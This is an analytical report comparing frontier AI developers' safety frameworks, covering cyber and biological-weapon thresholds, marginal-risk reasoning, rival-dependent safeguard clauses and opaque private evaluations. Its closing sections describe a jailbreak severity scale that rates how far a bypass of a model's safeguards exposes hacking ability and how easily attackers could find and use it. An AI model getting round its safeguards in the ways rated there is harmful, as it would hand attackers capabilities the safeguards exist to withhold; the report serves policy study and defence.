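| What the framework required for cyber | Safeguards against misuse and theft; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Nothing specific |
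| What the company did | Released the model generally, with safeguards | Limited access to selected organisations |

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available, which its framework allows for a High model with sufficient safeguards. Anthropic's policy has no cyberattack threshold, so it would not have blocked a general release of Mythos Preview over cyberattack risk. But Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing.

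OpenAI labeled GPT-5.5 "High", while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no label. The test results don't support inferring from this difference that Mythos Preview was safer, and Anthropic's decision to restrict the model suggests that the company considered it dangerous.

The restrictions were a precaution that also helped defenders. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Defenders can fix such flaws before attackers find them, as long as attackers don't have the same tool.

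By October, Anthropic had made Glasswing part of a wider programme with three levels of access. Defense Access allows approved security teams to analyse malware and check for flaws in systems they protect. Red Team Access also allows authorised simulated attacks. Specialized Access, for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks, has the fewest blocks, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

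To measure how much difference these levels make, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model was the same each time, so the range from 0 to 34 comes mainly from the safeguards. The score of 0 reflects Anthropic's filters, not the model's ability. Comparing the cyber scores of two companies' models therefore requires knowing whether the filters were on. Thresholds defined by ability require the score with the filters off.

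#### Voluntary limits compared with a written threshold

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview could be taken as evidence that a company doesn't need a cyber threshold to act carefully, since Anthropic set a stricter limit than OpenAI's High required. A written threshold may also be wrong in ways that become clear only once there is a real model to assess, as Anthropic found with its threshold for novel biological weapons. A company without one can decide from the evidence it has.

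The drawback of a voluntary limit is that outsiders have no rule to check it against. Anthropic did not have to show that a threshold allowed it to widen access in October. It could have widened access further, or released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, without breaching any cyber threshold in its policy. OpenAI's definitions of High are vague, but critics can at least argue that a model meets them and ask for evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

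One company's missing threshold can also affect another's safeguards. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI would assess the rival's model by its own definitions, so a model could set off this process even if its developer had never labelled it. In April 2026 Anthropic's restrictions gave OpenAI no such reason to relax its protections, but Anthropic's policy on cyberattacks did not guarantee that those restrictions would last.

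### Missing baselines and unstated attackers

Jackson and colleagues studied the main developers' cyber thresholds and found that they often leave out information a tester would need. The thresholds use words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without saying how large an effect counts, and many lack a clear baseline. They also often don't specify whether a model has to be dangerous in the hands of a novice or an expert.

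The missing skill level matters most for OpenAI's High threshold. Suppose a model can take over a well-defended network when an expert corrects it twice along the way, but fails whenever a beginner uses it. Whether it has removed a bottleneck depends on the user's skill, which OpenAI doesn't specify. Testers who used only beginners would probably rate the model below High.

Attackers range widely in skill. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand payment. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. AI lowered the skill needed in the first case and reduced the work for skilled attackers in the second. A threshold written for only one kind of attacker could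 miss the other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, recommends that companies specify the attacker in their cyber threat scenarios.

The criticism about baselines does not apply equally to every developer. Google DeepMind states its baseline, which is a world without generative AI. Amazon counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so its threshold rises whenever another company releases a capable model. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons of this kind can make a growing danger look normal, because each new model seems only slightly worse than the last.

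OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, but its High threshold for cyberattacks has no stated baseline. The framework uses 2021 as an example when it explains which dangers OpenAI tracks, so a reader could apply that date to cyberattacks too. But the "existing bottlenecks" in the cyberattack threshold could also mean those that exist today, in which case a model that only matched last year's models would remove none.

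Jackson and colleagues also object that companies treat thresholds as yes-or-no limits, although a model's success is a matter of probability. The April tests illustrate the problem. OpenAI's definition does not specify whether a model that completes three attacks in ten has "automated" them. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not care much about the difference. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 30%, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%:

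1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

That calculation assumes that failed attempts don't alert the defenders, which is less likely on a real network than in a simulation. Still, it suggests that a threshold should state both a success rate and the number of attempts allowed.

Their remaining criticism is that companies concentrate on new and spectacular attacks. Phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money, is neither new nor technically advanced, but AI can make the messages more convincing and cheaper to send in bulk. A model that helped only with phishing might never reach OpenAI's High, yet it could still cause a great deal of additional harm. It might reach Google DeepMind's level if the attacks counted as "high impact". Spectacular attacks still deserve attention, since a few successes against critical infrastructure could do more damage than many stolen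 passwords. But a company that tracks only these may miss a gradual increase in ordinary cybercrime.

More precise definitions are possible. Magic's tenfold fall in cost and Meta's month of expert work are figures that someone could try to measure, and Anterola and colleagues have proposed a common minimum based on expected financial damage. In its 2023 beta framework, OpenAI suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it made operators more than twice as productive on key cyber tasks. That rule would also have covered a model that helps skilled hackers without automating their work, which the current wording may not cover. OpenAI dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

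## What outside reviewers and regulators cannot compare

A careful reader can work out how two companies' definitions differ, as with those for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but still not know whether the companies' findings agree. The companies run most of the tests in private and decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. They also track different dangers and sometimes rewrite a threshold between models.

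### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Few companies promise to let outsiders check their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet or contribute to its testing plans. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Anthropic scored highest on having outsiders repeat its tests, at 50%, but it could choose whether to involve them.

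Companies have some good reasons to keep their test questions private. Questions about pathogens can be hazardous in themselves, and a model trained on published questions may remember the answers. But a reviewer with scores from two private tests cannot convert one score into the other.

Even a simple number can be hard to compare. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November 2026, proposes perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8.

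The result depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2³⁰⁰, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150:

2^(300/100) = 8

2^(300/150) = 4

The second model appears much better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Researchers can correct for this if they know how each company did the calculation. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and said that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model more dangerous without making it better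 at predicting text.

### Who decides that the evidence is enough

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also decides when to test again. When it updates a released model, it repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and the company also believes that the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.

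Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument instead of setting test results in advance, but concedes that companies may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like. OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group taking part. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage of a model's development "may be reviewed" with that group, so it did not commit to a review every time.

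This discretion matters to a regulator checking whether a company has kept its word, especially now that some laws refer to these frameworks. A company that has written that it "may consider" a pause can carry on without breaking any promise. Stelling and colleagues found such phrases in most frameworks' provisions on pausing and scored them lower than firm commitments.

### Dangers that only some companies track

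Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer does. Someone comparing the two companies' latest models on this danger could find a threshold result for Google's model, but the only OpenAI counterpart would be a tier in its separate Frontier Governance Framework.

The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but says OpenAI should still test for it. In the 2023 version of the framework, even the High level described a model roughly as persuasive as someone who could change a country's politics. The essay argues that a company should track such risks "long before they become problems". This is a good objection, because a company can test for a danger without committing to solve it alone.

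Companies rarely explain which dangers they leave out. Stelling and colleagues looked for four areas of danger (cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and automated AI research), and only Google DeepMind covered them all. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their omissions. Cohere said it left out radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves because research on their likelihood was still immature.

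OpenAI publishes five conditions a danger must meet to be tracked: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. But OpenAI does not say which condition each excluded danger fails. This omission matters most for "measurable", because a danger that nobody can measure yet may be just as serious as one that researchers can.

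### Definitions that change between models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the company's framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Stelling and colleagues compared the second and third and found that several thresholds had become less specific.

| Threshold | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Refers to "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
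| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds, with quantitative benchmarks | One definition, without the benchmarks |
| Automated AI research | Substantially faster progress, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024 | Substantially faster progress than "historical rates" |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came out under version 2.0 and Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0, so their results are not directly comparable.

The last row also shows how removing a figure makes companies harder to compare. Suppose AI research began to move three times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling, so this pace would probably meet it. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement requires a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, so this pace would fall short. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 gave a doubling as an example, which outsiders could have checked this pace against. Version 3.0 gives no such figure,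 so they could only guess whether the pace met its threshold.

xAI's thresholds changed even more. Its draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds, and its final version that August left them out. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. xAI had not adopted the draft as a binding policy, so it broke no rule, but anyone who had planned to judge Grok 4 against those thresholds no longer could.

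OpenAI's planned rewrite of its framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported, may soon create a similar problem. If the rewrite changes the Critical level, the same label may mean different things for Astra and its successors.

### What counting commitments can show

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine features, such as capability thresholds and protection of model weights. Nine frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. The two groups of nine differ because Magic's framework had thresholds but no conditions for halting a release, and Naver's had the reverse.

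Stelling and colleagues judged how fully each framework met criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, and each of these four areas counted for a quarter of the total. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. One of two researchers first judged each criterion, and two others reviewed the results for consistency.

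The table sets the two comparisons side by side. The second column counts how many of METR's nine features each framework contains.

| Company | Features found by METR, of 9 | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues | Score for analysing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 21% |
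| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 5% |

Six companies have every feature on METR's list, yet their overall scores range from 18% to 34%. A count of features is reliable evidence of what a framework lacks, such as capability thresholds, but weak evidence of its quality, because a threshold set so high that no model will reach it before causing harm counts the same as a well-chosen one. METR does not present its work as a ranking, and its index of these documents, *Published company policies*, says that listing a policy does not endorse its substance.

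The scores contain more information but depend more on judgment. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped G42 write its framework. For readers interested in thresholds, the last column is more useful than the total, and OpenAI and Meta score highest in it. All the scores there are low because most companies use words such as "meaningful" without a figure, and none states how likely a severe harm would have to be to count as unacceptable.

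Like METR, Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. They scored only the published frameworks, so a company with careful but undocumented practices would score badly, while one that broke its promises could score well. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

The two comparisons also differ on what counts as a commitment to stop development. METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50%, the joint highest score, on their criterion for putting development on hold, partly because xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Five companies that METR credited with such conditions scored 25% or less on that criterion. Regulators should not treat either result as settled when two groups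 of specialists can read the same text so differently.

Both comparisons also predate the 2026 frameworks. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which contained a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 limited that commitment to certain competitive situations, so a simple "yes" for Anthropic on halting development would now be misleading.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers have to make these comparisons too, because their own rules refer to what other companies do.

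| Company | What it considers about others | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Whether a rival has released a model with dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, if it announces this, does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | What other public models can do and how well their developers protect them | It may accept more of the misuse risk that remains after safeguards. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if this matches or exceeds the security of similar models |
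| Anthropic (May 2025 to February 2026) | Whether another developer has passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards, because its own model would add little risk |
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Whether other relevant developers are following its recommendations for the industry | Anthropic aims to follow the stricter recommendations if it is confident that the others are doing so |

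The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported OpenAI's clause when it first appeared. Google DeepMind's clause has fewer conditions and does not itself require an announcement or safeguards stronger than a rival's. Anthropic's clause once allowed it to do less if others were careless. Anthropic now plans a basic level of protection regardless of what others do, and promises to do more if they are careful.

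Each clause requires a company to judge another company's model and safeguards. OpenAI would have to classify a rival's model without access to the rival's private tests, then compare the rival's safeguards with its own. If the rival reported the share of harmful requests it had blocked, and OpenAI measured how long skilled testers took to find a jailbreak, OpenAI could not tell from those figures whose safeguards were stronger.

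If OpenAI wrongly concluded that the rival's protections were weak, it might relax its own. The rival could then cite OpenAI's change as a reason to relax as well, even if neither company had been careless at the start. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would limit the damage only if OpenAI had measured the rival's protections correctly. Stelling and colleagues warn that when standards depend on rivals, one company's lower standard becomes the reference for the next. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum favours flexibility because fixed thresholds could penalise a careful company while others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

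OpenAI acknowledged the problem in November, writing that it increasingly makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It gave the example of its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". The company was arguing for shared standards, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. Still, it cannot apply its own clause properly without knowing whether other labs' standards are comparable.

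### How small increases add up

The clauses about rivals rely on marginal risk, which can give the opposite answer to a fixed baseline about the same model.

Suppose that 4% of novices could complete some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and that each new model raises the success rate by a tenth over the best model before it, so 10% would become 11%. Suppose also that every developer considers an increase of that size too small to matter.

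| Models released since 2021 | Novices who succeed | Compared with the previous model | Compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 8.6% | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 16 | 18.4% | 1.1 times | 4.6 times |
| 24 | 39.4% | 1.1 times | 9.8 times |

The last figure comes from multiplying the 24 increases together:

1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8

Four companies that each released two models a year would reach this point in three years. No release would have looked dangerous compared with the one before it, yet novices would be almost ten times as likely to succeed. With a fixed baseline and a threshold of twice the 2021 rate, the eighth model would have triggered safeguards.

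Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If the 23rd model is already public and has no protections, withholding the 24th would prevent few attacks, because most attackers would use the 23rd. A company cannot use a fixed baseline to judge how much withholding its own model would achieve. However, this reasoning holds only while the earlier model remains available and unprotected. If its developer later adds filters or withdraws it, the newer one becomes the easiest to misuse.

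OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave other companies' current models out of the baseline for their main biological thresholds, but consider those models when deciding which safeguards are enough. A model can therefore still count as reaching the threshold while the safeguards that follow become weaker. Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk partly guards against this.

### Whether variety helps the field learn

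There is a case for letting companies keep their own definitions while nobody knows where the thresholds should lie. A vocabulary agreed in 2023 might have included that year's mistakes. Anthropic dropped its ASL-3 rule for models that can copy themselves after only a year, which would have been harder if every developer had adopted the rule. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had learned a great deal about its policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of using it.

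If variety helps the field learn, good practices should spread between companies, but the evidence for this is mixed. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, compared with a median of 18%. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best practice came from outside the five leading developers. For example, G42 had committed to annual external audits, and Naver to testing every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Smaller companies may find such promises easier to make because they expect less pressure to carry them out, so this is only modest evidence that variety produces useful ideas.

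The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing practices would score 75% and the median score is 20%. Many of these practices, such as internal audits and board risk committees, have been common in banking and aviation for decades, so AI companies do not need to discover them by experiment.

Even the best existing practices for analysing risk, which includes setting thresholds, would score only 39%. No company has a method that the others could copy, so the argument for variety is stronger here. But companies can learn from different thresholds only if someone can compare the results. An evaluator would have to apply OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions to the same model to find out which identifies dangerous models sooner, and that is difficult when tests are private.

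Learning also depends on companies explaining why they change their policies. Google DeepMind may have had a good reason to drop its example of a doubling in the pace of AI research. The figure might have been impossible to measure, or it might have triggered too early. Either explanation would have been useful to Anthropic, which uses a doubling in its own threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for the change. Anthropic did publish its reasons for giving up its unconditional promise to pause, so critics could dispute them.

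## Using the Frontier Model Forum's shared terms

Six leading developers work on common terms through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The membership was the same in June 2026, according to the executive director's testimony to a US congressional subcommittee (Meserole, *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). Members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute to the Forum (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025). Six of the twelve companies whose published frameworks METR compares, including xAI and NVIDIA, are not members, so a consensus within the Forum would cover only half of them.

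The Forum's papers help a reader identify what kind of thing a label describes. For example, they show that OpenAI and Meta use "High" for different decisions. They are much less useful for comparing levels of risk or protection, because the Forum has not settled how much help to an attacker counts as "significant" or how well safeguards must work.

### Four types of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, sorts thresholds by what a developer has to measure.

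| Type | What the developer measures | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used to train the model | Easy to measure | A smaller model can be dangerous and a larger one harmless |
| Risk | Likelihood and size of the harm | Closest to what society cares about | Nobody can yet estimate it reliably |
| Capability | What the model can do | Easier to test than risk, and a better sign of danger than compute | Leaves out how people will use the model |
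| Outcome-based | Whether the model enables a defined disaster scenario | Connects ability to real harm | Complete and realistic scenarios are hard to write |

Capability thresholds became the most common type because they were a workable compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no comparable data. Compute is easy to measure, but better algorithms may let a developer build a dangerous model with less of it than expected. The Forum therefore recommends using compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

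These categories explain why Meta's 2025 framework, whose thresholds are outcome-based, looks unlike those of OpenAI and Amazon, which start with abilities.

Definitions that mix the types are harder to classify. In a 2026 table of members' cyber thresholds, the Forum lists Google DeepMind's as a capability threshold, but the definition depends on how much expected harm a model adds, which is closer to a risk threshold without a number. A reader relying on the table would miss why a model can be High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's level. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research, which concerns the pace of AI progress, does not fit any of the four types well.

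### Thresholds before and after safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) makes the most useful distinction for comparing labels. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. An "acceptable development or deployment threshold" is the standard that a model with such an ability must meet, with its safeguards in place, before the developer releases it or trains it further.

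Good safeguards can bring a model up to the deployment standard, but the model remains past the enabling threshold.

The table places each member's terms in this scheme, using the Forum's 2025 examples and adding Anthropic's current terms. The Forum gave no Google example for deployment, so that entry is the safety case that Google DeepMind's framework requires.

| Member | Enabling capability threshold | Acceptable development or deployment threshold |
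|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Safeguards that "appropriately mitigate the risks" |
| Anthropic | Capability Thresholds (2025); CB-1 and CB-2 (now) | Safeguards Assessment (2025); judgment of remaining risk in Risk Reports (now) |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Safety case |
| Meta (2025) | Enabling capabilities, such as "PhD level proficiency in biology" | Moderate, High and Critical |
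| Microsoft | Capability thresholds, rated Low to Critical | Mitigations that "effectively reduce potential harms" |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

OpenAI's High and Meta's High fall in different columns, so the two companies could apply these labels to the same model without disagreeing about what it can do.

A reader can sort labels outside the table the same way. xAI's limit on answers to restricted requests is a deployment threshold, because better filters would change the result. OpenAI's 2023 grades covered both kinds, and ASL-3 is neither, because it refers to the safeguards themselves.

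The Forum lists Microsoft's ratings on the enabling side, but they may already take protections into account. To find out whether a "High" from Microsoft does, readers need to check the model's system card or whatever else Microsoft has published about the rating.

The deployment column is also the hardest to compare. The companies describe dangerous abilities in enough detail for comparison, but their standards for safeguards depend on the words "appropriately", "effectively" and "sufficiently". If skilled testers needed ten hours to get past one company's filters and a hundred hours to get past another's, both companies could still say they had met their own standards.

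#### Where members still differ

The Forum acknowledges that its members had not agreed on a baseline for judging a model's ability. In 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline, while Amazon, Microsoft and Meta used baselines that change as the field advances. Microsoft's included open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and Meta's included other frontier models.

The Forum suggests, as one option, that each developer commit to safety standards at least as strict as those common in the field and share enough about its safeguards for others to judge them. Sharing this information would make comparison much easier. The commitment on standards is weaker than it sounds, because the common standard could fall if several developers relaxed their safeguards together.

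The Forum also notes that there is no standard figure for catastrophic damage. It uses "tens of billions of dollars", while OpenAI's framework refers to hundreds of billions. A cyberattack that caused $50 billion in damage would be catastrophic by the Forum's description but fall below OpenAI's financial threshold, although it might still meet OpenAI's definition if enough people died or were gravely injured. The catastrophic level in the UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites for comparison, starts at tens of billions of pounds or more than 1,000 deaths.

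### The common threshold for biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum came closest to a shared definition in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published in May 2025 after discussions with academics and government experts. It reported an emerging consensus on one core threshold, which a model crosses if it gives people with little scientific training significantly more help than other available resources do in acquiring, making or using a biological threat.

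A novice would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials to build a weapon, even with help from a model that crosses this threshold. The Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs more assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum found full agreement only on the danger from low-skilled people. Several members also had thresholds for helping experts, but the Forum did not define a common one.

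In practice the core threshold corresponds to OpenAI's High, to what Anthropic then called CBRN-3 and now calls CB-1, and to Google DeepMind's first CBRN level. Microsoft's levels are harder to match, as the Forum's appendix of members' wordings shows. OpenAI's "novice" is someone with a basic relevant technical background, while Microsoft gives a STEM education as its example of a "medium-skilled" person. A model that gave a recent biology graduate meaningful help with a known weapon would be High at both companies. A model that significantly lowered the barriers for someone with no scientific training would be Critical at Microsoft but probably only High at OpenAI.

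The Forum's own wording can also mislead. It says a model crosses "a critical biosafety threshold" when it gives this kind of help to low-skilled people, but OpenAI calls that level High and uses Critical for something well beyond it.

#### Which evidence counts

The Forum also lists five abilities that would be strong signs that a model had crossed the core threshold, provided the model is significantly better at them than other available resources:

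- generating or judging ideas for a biological threat
- helping to acquire materials and equipment
- helping with design and formulation
- helping with release
- doing biological research autonomously

It recommends that developers combine several kinds of test, since no single result is likely to be conclusive. A reviewer reading a system card can use the list to check which of the five the developer tested and which it left out. The list does not specify how many are enough, and the Forum concedes that the right combination of evidence is still unclear.

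The item on autonomous research also spans two of OpenAI's levels, because OpenAI's Critical level includes models that can make a regulated pathogen by themselves. A strong result on autonomy could therefore be evidence for the Forum's core threshold and for OpenAI's Critical level, which is above it.

#### How members' wording has moved since

The Forum recorded its members' thresholds as they stood in May 2025. OpenAI's definition has not changed since then, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have rewritten theirs.

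| | May 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: who gets help | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" | People with "basic technical backgrounds" |
| Anthropic: with what | Obtaining, producing *or* deploying a CBRN weapon | Creating or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, *and* deploying it |
| Anthropic: baseline | Online resources of 2023 | None stated |
| Google DeepMind: who gets help | A "low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
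| Google DeepMind: result | Substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | Added expected harm at severe scale |
| Google DeepMind: baseline | None in the threshold itself | A world without generative AI |

Anthropic has dropped a baseline and Google DeepMind has added one, so they have moved in opposite directions on a question the Forum had called open. Anthropic's change from "or" to "and" also moves it away from the Forum's definition, which covers help with any one of the steps.

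All three companies still worry about a model that helps people of limited means use a known weapon, so the general agreement holds despite these changes. But the brief's quotations are out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists briefs of this type up to July 2026 but no revised edition. Anyone comparing models from 2026 should take the general idea from the Forum and the wording from the companies' current frameworks.

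### A looser agreement on cyberattacks

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported a similar consensus on cyberattacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. It identified two core thresholds. One is for a model that significantly enables people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is for a system that carries out a whole attack without human help.

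The members' own cyber definitions match these thresholds less closely than their biological definitions match the shared biological thresholds. Only Amazon and Microsoft specify an attacker with limited skill. The definitions of Anthropic (at the time), Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI do not, so "non-expert uplift" may be a shared concern, but most of the companies had not written it down as a threshold. Google DeepMind's definition does not mention automation either.

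Full automation is easier to find in the texts, but OpenAI's High and Critical levels can both involve it. Saying that a model has crossed the Forum's autonomy threshold would therefore not show which of the two it had reached. The threshold would also need to specify how well defended the target has to be, and the Forum found little agreement on what counts as good security practice.

The reported consensus was also short-lived and did not commit any member to keeping a threshold. The Forum's table quotes Anthropic's policy on "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but Anthropic's new policy removed that category on 24 February, eleven days after the Forum published its report.

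"Significant" is also still undefined. In its 2025 brief on biology, the Forum wrote that it might be useful to agree on what "significant" uplift means, because the ambiguity makes companies' benchmarks harder to compare. It repeated the suggestion in its 2026 report on cyberattacks. Until members agree on how much uplift is significant, two of them can adopt the Forum's wording and still draw opposite conclusions from the same test result.

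### Severity ratings for jailbreaks

The Forum's newest scale rates failures of safeguards. It arose because people use "jailbreak" both for a trick that gets a model to say something mildly forbidden and for one that exposes its full hacking ability. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it had been working on with partners in its Glasswing programme. The levels ran from CJS-0 (informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic wanted developers and governments to have consistent terms for describing a jailbreak's risk.

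The Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware called it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. Under the Forum's framework, a reviewer gives a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
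|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | The attacker gets roughly what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target only | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort, and the model does the work |
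| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure how serious the jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The reviewer adds the results into a final rating from low to critical. Simple addition could give odd answers. A well-known trick that gives attackers little might score 1 for gain and 3 on everything else:

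1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10

A jailbreak that exposes nearly everything the model can do, but is narrow and hard to find and use, might score 3 for gain and 1 on everything else:

3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6

To limit this effect, the Forum treats capability gain as the most important score and uses it to set both a minimum and a maximum for the others.

#### What the scale takes from software security

The model for this is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. CVSS considers how easily someone can exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do, then gives the flaw a score and a rating from low to critical. Companies use these ratings to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article on the July draft, argues that any type of security problem that can't be fully solved needs a standard way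 to describe severity, a lesson the software industry took two decades to learn.

The main CVSS score describes properties of a flaw that should stay constant over time, while a jailbreak's rating depends on what else attackers could use at the time of the rating. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even if the model behaved identically, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

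A fall in the number of Critical jailbreaks could therefore mean that developers had improved their safeguards, or only that attackers had better alternatives. Assessments of marginal risk have the same problem. To compare jailbreaks from different years, a reader would need the date of each rating and the tools the reviewer compared the jailbreak against.

#### Another meaning of "critical"

"Critical" already refers to a level of ability in OpenAI's framework and to the severity of a software flaw, and it can now also mean a serious failure of a model's safeguards. A researcher could report using a jailbreak rated Low on a model rated Critical to find a critical flaw in Linux, where the labels describe the severity of the jailbreak, the ability of the model and the severity of the flaw.

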